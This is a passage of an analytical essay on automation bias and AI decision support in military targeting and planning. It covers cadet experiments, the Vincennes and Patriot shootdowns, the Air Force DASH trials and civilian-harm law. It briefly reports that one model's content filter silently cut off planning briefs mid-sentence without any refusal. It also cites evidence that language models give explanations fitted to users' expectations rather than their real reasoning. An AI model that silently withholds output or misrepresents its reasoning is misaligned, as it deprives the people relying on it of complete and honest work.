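The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are the number of mistakes divided by all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The sample sizes confirm this. The 702 members of the public judged five easier aircraft each, which makes 3,510 trials. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 of those trials should have included it, close to the 1,592 in the paper. The same calculation gives 524 for the cadets, against a reported 516. Participants could not follow wrong advice on the trials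 where the advice was right, which make up about half of each denominator.

The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that uses only trials with wrong advice. It adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, and accounts for each person answering several times. These adjustments barely change the result, since simply halving the denominator gives 7.8% and 18.0%. The model covers 870 trials, fewer than the expected 1,054, probably because some participants skipped questions the model relies on.

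The higher pair of percentages is the better estimate of how often wrong advice misleads people. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap, but the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

The 45% figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. If the advice was right in half the trials, 45% of all trials is about 90% of the trials with right advice, and it is hard to believe that people turned down good advice that often. Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted someone as following advice only if that person switched answers. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", heard the AI agree, and kept the answer would then count as averse to the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

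The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did as well on the easier trials, they started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 trials with right advice. They switched in 29 of those, so they rejected useful advice about half the time. The public scored 52% in practice, and the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80%, or 72% if their accuracy had risen to 65% by the real trials. The cadets may therefore have been better at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice, although the paper reports no difference between the groups in algorithm aversion. The correction also undermines the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, because in most of the trials counted as aversion, participants probably already agreed with the advice.

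Which error does more harm depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose cadets with these rough rates judge 1,000 aircraft with a system that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the cadet is right. The cadets would get 230 wrong on their own and about 136 wrong with the system's help: 8 because they followed wrong advice (automation bias), 105 because they rejected right advice, and 23 because they and the system were both wrong. The system alone would get 100 wrong. A commander who addressed only automation bias would miss the 105 errors that came from rejecting right advice.

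### What a test of cadets can show about commanders

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in warfare and AI helps explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of AI background, but in the study's model neither that index nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. This gives some reason to doubt the explanation, and something else about the cadets may matter more.

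Skill at the task is one possible explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, even though practice rounds had no time limit and nothing obscured the aircraft. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer when a teammate disagrees, so switching may be sensible. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice answers are a crude measure of ability.

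The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to military education. The cadets were students at an American academy, while the public came from countries including Japan, Russia and Sweden. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets finished the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots had become ordinary tools for students. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but the decision to switch answers depends on a person's opinion of AI, which three years of using chatbots could change in either direction.

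Even a perfect comparison using cadets would provide only limited evidence about commanders. According to Defense One (2026), one of the study's hypotheses was that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty output. A ten-second limit in an online survey only weakly imitates those pressures, because no superior is demanding more targets and nobody dies if the answer is wrong.

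Participants may also have looked more independent than they would be in a headquarters, because they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the software's output first. On the easier trials, participants could also compare the advice with a picture and a guide that were independent of the adviser. The brigade officer looking at a flatbed truck had only evidence that the system had selected. The harder trials, in which participants could not confirm the answer, were closer to that officer's situation, but Kahn and colleagues left them out of these results because they wanted cases in which a participant could have known better.

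The experiment also could not detect the form of automation bias in which people fail to notice what a system leaves out. Participants never had to spot an aircraft that the AI had missed, and those who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. Some sources suspected this bias at Minab, where staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence. The cadets' 8.3% does not measure how often officers make that mistake.

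Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, but they hardly distinguished between an AI and a human. The public hardly responded to either distinction. Elsewhere the paper gives higher overall switching rates (14% for cadets instead of 6.5%) without explaining the discrepancy, so the ratio between the two conditions is more reliable than the rates themselves. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, this is good evidence that telling future officers about a system's testing changes how they use it. The adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more accurate than the other one, so cadets did not benefit from trusting it more.

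### Knowledge of AI and trust among senior officers

The public's answers came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults using the same aircraft task. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that experts and ordinary people make decisions of similar quality, so researchers could also learn something about elites from a public survey. The gap between the cadets and people their own age counts against that assumption, at least for this task.

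Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. People with a little more knowledge relied on them too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the strongest AI background. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. It suggests that a one-day introduction to AI could leave an officer more likely to over-trust it than no training would. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at a single point in time and did not train anyone, so they could not show that a course would take one person through the same pattern. Evidence about real experts is also limited, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

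The later study found no effect of AI background, but this does not necessarily contradict the curve. Its model tested for a straight-line relationship, so it may not have detected one that rises and then flattens. The matched sample was also less than a tenth of the size of the original one.

Senior officers have told researchers what would make them trust AI, but their answers don't show how they use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a design with nine such features, covering how a military uses a system, what the system achieves and who oversees it.

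The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They also tried to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

Lushenko's survey is evidence that officers don't *want* to defer uncritically, but an officer can sincerely prefer a precise, well-supervised system and still approve its recommendation at three in the morning without opening the file. Lushenko partly allows for this, noting that trust may amount to over-reliance and that officers may adopt a system because their leaders and colleagues do. Neither influence appears in a questionnaire that an officer fills in alone. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence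 on automation bias in a military population, and they suggest testing sergeants, other services and mid-career officers next.

### USS Vincennes: a climbing airliner reported as diving

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed about 290 people.

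Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar tracked objects and its displays showed their speed, course and height, but the crew had to decide what the objects were.

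The crew's first mistake began with a misleading signal. Warships and aircraft use a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one sends a query and the other replies with a code. Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout, but early in the flight an operator's console briefly showed a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the query at the area around the airport, and this area did not follow the airliner unless somebody moved it by hand. The weather that day carried signals unusually far, so the console may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight.

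The second mistake concerned altitude. As the aircraft approached, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, eventually shouting. The ship's data tapes show that it climbed steadily until the missiles struck, and the petty officer's own console would have shown the climb. Medical specialists on the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced that an attack has begun may unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit. The senior air-defence officer didn't check his own console before passing the report to the captain, Will Rogers. The officer told investigators that he had relied on people he knew to be dependable.

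The crew trusted one false cue from their equipment and overlooked several correct ones, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes the case well. The officers believed each other, and as far as the inquiry could establish, nobody looked at the altitude reading and decided that the computer was wrong. A rule telling them to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped, but a habit of reading the altitude aloud might have.

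Several earlier decisions made the mistakes more likely:

- The large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. To see it, they had to look away to a smaller readout.
- Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a different post. The replacement had not finished qualifying for the job, which in the view of General George Crist, head of US Central Command, removed a check on the reports.
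- So many people were using the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get information across.
- The ship had deployed early and missed two exercises designed for the region.

The crew's recent experience also suggested that the aircraft was a fighter. In the month before the accident, American ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But a nearby air traffic centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. Crews rarely challenge airliners they recognise, so anyone who judged the danger from past challenges would greatly underestimate how often an unknown aircraft was harmless.

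The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that range could still attack and this one had not answered repeated warnings. He wrote that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept the aircraft in the category "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably acted the same way. If so, the category mattered more than the altitude mistake, because it required the airliner to show that it was not hostile when it may not have been listening to the ship's warnings.

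Crowe had a stake in how the incident was judged. In his first public account, he had said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Investigators found both claims false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But he was right that time was short. Rogers was directing a gun battle when he learned of the possible threat, about four minutes before he decided to fire, and he had less than a minute for the final decision.

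### Patriot: trusting a wrong classification

The crews of American Patriot batteries made a more recognisable automation error during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks incoming objects, classifies them by fixed criteria and can shoot them down. On 22 March, it misclassified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew launched an interceptor, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. On 2 April, the software misclassified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and two Patriot missiles shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (date and name from The Register, 2004).

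The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the first mistake happened. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent towards its base fitted them. The aircraft's IFF had failed without the crew's knowledge, probably because of a power fault. The battery might have recognised the aircraft by a second, simpler code, but nobody had loaded it. With its communications equipment still on the way from the United States, the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

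The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had prepared them for generic threats, but not for the missiles Iraq had or for recognising false alarms. The Ministry of Defence board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

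News reports made the crews sound either more careless or less involved than the inquiries did. The Register described "inexperienced US troops", but the British board's summary states that the crew were fully trained. SpaceNews reported that Patriots had "too much autonomy". That word can mislead, because the board used "autonomous" to describe a battery working apart from its headquarters, and people launched the missile at the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that operators learned to trust the software. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also mentions a third incident, which did not involve a Patriot crew's decision to fire because an American fighter pilot bombed a Patriot radar.

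The Defense Science Board explains that Patriot's designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks. Trusting its software would have been reasonable in that kind of war. In the 30 days the Board studied, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. With 400 incoming missiles and the same number of friendly flights, only about 1% would be wrong. A crew that fired at every alarm would almost always be right under the heavier attack, but would regularly kill pilots on its own side in the war the Board studied.

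The same arithmetic applies to any system that searches a large population for a few targets, so the brigade's officer needed to know how many ordinary farm trucks scored above the threshold.

Some of the Patriot's faults would be easier to correct than those of a learned model, because programmers had written its criteria and the British board could say that they should have been narrower. However, the crew was under more pressure than in most targeting work, because they might have died if they had waited and the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile.

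### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The two inquiries seem to recommend opposite things. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system. On the *Vincennes*, people made nearly every important judgement, and better use of the computer's data could have shown them at least one serious mistake. More human control helps when people have good information and time to read it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either, so a second approval button would probably have helped only if somebody had also loaded the missing code and connected the battery to its headquarters.

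Some evidence suggests that training helps, but no one has tested this directly in combat units. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports exercises in which the software sometimes fails, so that staff practise catching its errors, and it fits the British board's complaint that Patriot crews had not trained to identify false alarms. Users may need more of this training as a system improves, because they see fewer mistakes in ordinary work. Exercises in which the software always failed could lead officers to reject good advice.

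According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a 2025 review of automation bias by G. Romeo and D. Conti, the most effective display designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, and those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A headquarters might therefore do better to ask an officer for one piece of independent evidence than to add a paragraph on why the software chose the target. The review was not confined to armed forces, so the size of the effect in a targeting cell is unknown.

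After the *Vincennes* incident, Crowe wanted the Navy to consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate vital data from everything else. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but the US Department of Defense report describes no trial of them. Crist also suggested measuring how stress affects crews during simulated battles, which would be one way to test whether a new display works in those conditions.

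Some useful measures don't depend on anyone's judgement under pressure, and they reduce the number of doubtful cases that reach a person with one minute to decide. The Defense Science Board called for working identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The British board recommended closer coordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. That warning would have let the Tornado's crew use the existing procedures for flying without IFF.

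Doctrine is the hardest remedy to study in a laboratory. The Patriot crew did what their instructors had taught them, much as some Israeli officers made very brief checks because their superiors required little more. Kahn and colleagues accept that if staff trust software more than its accuracy warrants because procedure requires it, senior leaders are at fault, not an individual's bias. They propose team experiments. Researchers could usefully give several teams the same flawed system, order some to favour speed and others to favour checking, and count how often each team follows wrong advice and rejects right advice.

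## AI-generated courses of action: choosing among options a machine has drafted

A commander approving a plan chooses among several courses of action, which seems to leave more room for judgement than the yes-or-no decision to approve a target. But someone has to draft those options first, and armed forces are now testing software that does this.

### From an order to a recommendation

An American staff begins with mission analysis, in which officers read the order from higher headquarters, the intelligence and the commander's first guidance, and state the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) lists what the officers must settle, including which tasks the order implies, which statements are facts and which are assumptions, and what the commander still needs to know.

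The staff then drafts a few different plans and wargames each one, playing it through with someone acting as the enemy. It compares the plans on criteria such as speed and risk, and recommends one. The commander can accept it, pick another, combine two, or tell the staff to keep working.

*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that gives a language model military doctrine. A commander enters the mission as text or images and receives courses of action within seconds. Developers have also proposed AI wargaming to evaluate the options, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). A headquarters that linked such tools could give its commander a ranked list of plans, with predicted results, before any officer had worked through the problem.

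Staff officers learn a lot by drafting plans themselves. An officer who has spent a morning trying and failing to plan a river crossing for supply trucks on the southern route knows why that route won't work, and can say so at once if the northern bridge collapses.

### How the choice narrows

Suppose a brigade has to reopen a road to a besieged town. Its software drafts two plans, a direct attack along the road and a slower move through the hills. The militia holding the road has twice let aid convoys pass after talks with a local mayor, but this is recorded only in a liaison officer's notebook. The software therefore does not include negotiating passage among the options it gives the commander.

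Commanders chose from options drafted by other people long before AI, and human staffs overlook things too. With a human staff, though, a commander can ask a roomful of officers what else they considered, and the liaison officer may be among them. In a 2024 UK government concept note, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle warn that even plentiful, accurate data can mislead people who don't know that something is missing from it. They add that people can sometimes guess what is missing, which is harder for machines.

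The scoring narrows the choice further. Here the software gives each plan marks out of ten:

| | Speed | Avoiding own losses | Sparing the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack along the road | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Move through the hills | 4 | 7 | 8 |

If speed carries 60% of the weight and the other two criteria 20% each, the attack wins by 6.8 to 5.4. With equal weights, the hills win by 6.3 to 5.3. The order flips when the weight on speed falls below about 44%. A commander who sees only the totals will see a clear winner, but that result may depend on a weight somebody set months ago for a different kind of operation. In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army warns about such numbers with an example from the Vietnam War. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara relied on the "body count" of enemy dead, which was easy to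 add up but a poor guide to who was winning.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that decision-support systems can undermine careful judgement through framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded or arranged. Readers also can't easily tell what a fluent summary omits.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured such omissions in mission analysis. They gave twenty language models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and checked the resulting briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts had written. The best model met 62% of the requirements. Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that called for a planning judgement. About 60% of the failures were omissions and fewer than 2% were false or unsupported statements, although the method could not classify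 28% of the failures.

In one scenario, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while a separate plan for regime change awaits a political decision. A good brief should include a warning to keep the two apart, because mixing them would support the accusation that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. A brief can omit this warning even if every sentence in it is accurate.

The models also met only 31% of the requirements for the commander's information needs. This gap is serious because that part of a brief sets out what the commander should ask before choosing. One model's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and most of those on another, in mid-sentence and with no refusal message. A headquarters using that model could lose options because of a rule the software company had written for other customers.

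The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which sells AI to armed forces. They did not test human planners, so the 62% doesn't show that people do better. Still, the result shows that a commander should not assume a well-written brief is complete.

### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has tested planning software since April 2025 in a series of two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers from several companies and one Air Force team build prototype tools in Las Vegas near battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Crews then use the tools in simulated combat.

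The official accounts come from Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first trial, in which battle managers worked through a scenario with their ordinary tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because the software always came second, some of the improvement may reflect practice, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

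The second trial, in July 2025, dealt with matching weapons to targets, and the third, that September, with complete courses of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a 2026 trial that combined all three functions.

| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible and permitted actions | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers | Similar to human errors |
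| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Similar to human errors overall, but some options unworkable |
| DASH 3 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | No invented content observed |
| Combined trial | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time | No figure given |

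The last row is based on one captain's estimate. The speed gain reported for the second trial also depends on what people counted. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain per option from the figures in the table. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave a figure of sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

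The mistakes in that trial were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the sensor. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and said that for the foreseeable future people would have to confirm that plans were viable.

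Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, so an officer who spent 12 seconds on each would need an hour for a single problem. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, though a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At those rates, a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid options before the correction and fewer than 30 after it. As with ranked targets, officers would mostly study the options at the top. Some tools gave reasons for their rankings, and battle managers said these made them more confident.

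A short list is much easier to check. If an officer spent a minute on each of ten options, the whole process would take just over ten minutes, almost six minutes less than the human crew needed to draft three.

### Better plans than people made, in one difficult hour

The third trial is the best evidence for the software. Fewer than half of the plans produced by people working alone would have worked, compared with nearly all of the best tool's plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) attributes the difference to memory. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's aims and tables of missile and jammer performance. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered it, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget."

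Software can therefore help by relieving overload, and it may also suggest options that nobody present would have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, he thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

Planning software does not necessarily make officers plan mechanically, either. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an earlier comparison at Fort Leavenworth, in which eight Army officers planned by hand and eight others used a set of planning aids. The experimenters had worried that the aids would produce predictable, by-the-book plans, but they found no evidence of this. However, there was only one team on each side, so only a large difference would have shown up.

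The 48% for people is not a normal rate for military planning. Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their usual training, giving them one hour to solve problems spanning air, sea, space and cyber operations. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 97% came from the best of several tools, and the company that made it had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could read them. In a real crisis, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

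Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is weak evidence of whether the software would now avoid the infrared mistake from July.

### What the trials did not count

The published results measure how many plans were produced, how fast, and what share were viable. They do not show whether officers understood the plans they chose, how often they changed them, or whether the changes helped. For the third trial, Henley compares people working alone with the software's own output, but gives no viability figure for people working with the software, which is how the Air Force wants to use it.

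First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so officers evidently did some rewriting. She said this had increased her trust in the system. Her trust may have been well placed, but to know, we would have to count the bad plans she accepted and the good ones she rejected, as researchers did in the experiments with West Point cadets.

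Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork in the second trial. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that, after a further trial in July 2026, one of the laboratory's leads said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. But Henley's accounts don't give the workload figures or show what operators did with the attention they saved.

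Mucheberger's satellite example shows why understanding an option matters. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The options that add most to an officer's own ideas are often the hardest for that officer to check. A headquarters could have a space officer check the satellite plan, but this would use up some of the time saved.

Combining the tools makes their output harder to check. In the combined trial, the first function recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third built a plan around each pairing of action and means, in order of rank. If the first omits an action, the other two cannot restore it. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 73% of the time. Ohlund's stated aim is to give commanders "the highest quality menu of decisions". Battle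 managers in the trial tested the tools' logic and told the developers beside them what was wrong with it, but a commander who receives the finished menu has less access to that logic than they had.

### Predicting how a plan will end

A plan is viable if forces can carry it out, but a viable plan may still fail to achieve its purpose. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains why software is poor at predicting whether a plan will succeed. The title refers to the oracle that told King Croesus he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and destroyed his own empire.

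No amount of data can remove all the uncertainty in war. A thousand tosses of a fair coin will show that heads comes up about half the time, but they won't help anyone predict the next toss. Similarly, more data on an enemy commander may show how often he retreats, but not what he will do next. He may also change his habits because he knows someone is studying them.

The data are also scarce and skewed. Even with enormous numbers of measurements and well-understood physical laws, meteorologists can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Military modelers have far less data, because uprisings number in the hundreds at most and enemies hide their most valuable weapons. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

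They suggest more careful wording for the outputs. Instead of giving a 90% chance of an uprising, a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version gives the officer a reason to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Asking a language model to explain its answer may not help. Probasco and colleagues cite evidence that such models produce justifications that fit the user's expectations and don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

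None of this contradicts the DASH results. The courses of action in the third trial dealt with fuel, routes, timing and which aircraft should fly together, much of which is arithmetic. A commander has good reason to trust software to calculate whether a tanker can reach a bomber in time, but much less reason to trust its prediction of whether a garrison will surrender after being bombed. The danger is that both answers appear in the same plan with the same kind of percentage beside them.

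Probasco and colleagues want commanders to keep using these systems, but with safeguards. They recommend criteria for when a unit may use one and when it must stop, qualifications for operators, repeated certification of whole units, an AI safety officer in each unit, and records of what goes wrong. These measures would help most with errors that people can recognise afterwards. A wrong prediction about a whole campaign is harder to recognise, because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have turned out.

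### Advice on whether to fight

Political leaders face the most severe form of this difficulty when they decide whether to go to war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines a principle from the just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is morally permissible. The principle forbids starting a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and software that estimates probabilities seems well suited to applying it.

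Renic takes the case for such advice seriously. Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances and have started wars out of revenge, fear or frustration. Software has no grievances and might show them that a war is unwinnable.

Renic's main objection is that somebody must define success before a machine can estimate its probability. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each would have a different probability. In Libya in 2011, software would presumably have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory, but the country then collapsed politically. Renic also doubts that anyone can quantify morale, will and luck. In February 2022, many experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly, and a model that compared tanks and budgets would probably have predicted the same.

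He fears the software will also change the people using it. A system that keeps presenting possible strikes may encourage action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. He recommends deliberately keeping the process somewhat slow, so that leaders have time to argue about what a war is for.

Renic does not test whether leaders decide worse with AI advice than without it, and the human record he describes would be easy to improve on. Software could support the caution he wants, for example by listing past wars that leaders expected to win in weeks but that lasted for years. Such a list would only prompt discussion, which is a much more modest use of software than estimating the probability of victory.

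*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) adds the practical problem that leaders may be unable to learn whether a system's advice was right. If a system interprets troop movements as preparation for an attack and a government strikes first, almost nothing can show afterwards that the interpretation was wrong, because the attack may have been coming. The failure of a code, by comparison, can come to light because the enemy acts on the messages it reads. Each war also tends to involve a new enemy, so leaders cannot build up a record of how good the advice is. The paper therefore emphasises integrators, the people who fit a system into an organisation and explain developers and users to each other. Integrators can make sure leaders know what an output means, but they cannot provide a record of how good the system's advice has been.

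### Learning alongside the software

If officers lose their grasp of plans they did not draft, one remedy is to have them and the software learn from each other. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2021) calls this co-learning and has designed patterns of interaction to encourage it. In one, a person learns from the machine by reviewing a report of its actions. In another, the person teaches the machine something new. Supporters of co-learning hope that both will learn about the task and each other's limits, so that people rely on the machine about as much as its performance warrants.

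At the besieged town, the staff could use the first pattern to find from the software's report that the software had evaluated only military routes. With the second, the liaison officer could teach the software that the militia sometimes negotiates. Unlike choosing from a ranked list, both steps require officers to think about the problem themselves.

There is still little evidence for this. In a TNO study, 35 people carried out a simulated search-and-rescue task on a computer with a robot partner that a TNO employee secretly controlled. This is a sensible way to study how people behave before the technology exists, but a human operator understands a correction far better than most software would, so the test cannot show that a planning system would learn the right lesson from the liaison officer. Rescue teams also find out quickly whether they have found the victim. Staffs can get similar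 feedback in exercises, but if Müller and colleagues are right, leaders deciding on war would get almost none.

Co-learning could also weaken a commander's judgement. A system that adapts to a commander who likes bold attacks may offer more of them, and the commander may take the growing agreement as a sign that both are improving. Commanders also change posts every few years, so a successor could inherit a system adapted to somebody else. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) concludes that no single solution will secure human control, and that designers need to work on it throughout analysis, design and evaluation. This work would include checking what a system has learned from its users.

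DASH already includes part of this idea. Battle managers corrected the tools during each event, and in the combined trial the number and quality of the plans rose in the second week. But programmers made the changes to the tools, and the published figures track improvement in the software more closely than improvement in the officers.

A trial of co-learning could test the officers directly. Each officer would write a rough plan before seeing the software's options, so evaluators could see what the officer changed afterwards and why. The evaluators would plant flaws in some of the options, such as relying on an infrared weapon under cloud. After several weeks, they would take the software away and have the officers plan a new operation. If the officers planned better than before and had caught more of the flaws, co-learning would have kept them using their own judgement. If they had become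 faster with the software but worse without it, the commander would be depending more on the software's options than at the start.

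## Estimating civilian harm: what the law asks of the commander

Once a commander has chosen a plan, whether staff or software drafted it, someone must still judge whether each attack is proportionate. Software increasingly estimates how many civilians an attack will kill, which is one part of that judgement.

### What the treaty requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property would together be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule, known as proportionality, is also customary law, so it binds states that have not ratified the treaty, including the United States and Israel.

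Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations. In addition, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include staff officers as well as the commander, must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, as far as feasible
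- refrain from launching an attack that they expect to be disproportionate.

Commanders must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. Queguiner notes in an inventory of these precautions that they are required only as far as is feasible. A platoon under fire can do less than a headquarters with a week to plan.

Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, treats proportionality as a last safeguard, relevant only when commanders have taken every feasible precaution and still expect some civilians to suffer. A commander who could easily spare a family by waiting until they leave for work cannot justify killing them by citing the value of the target.

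### The reasonable commander

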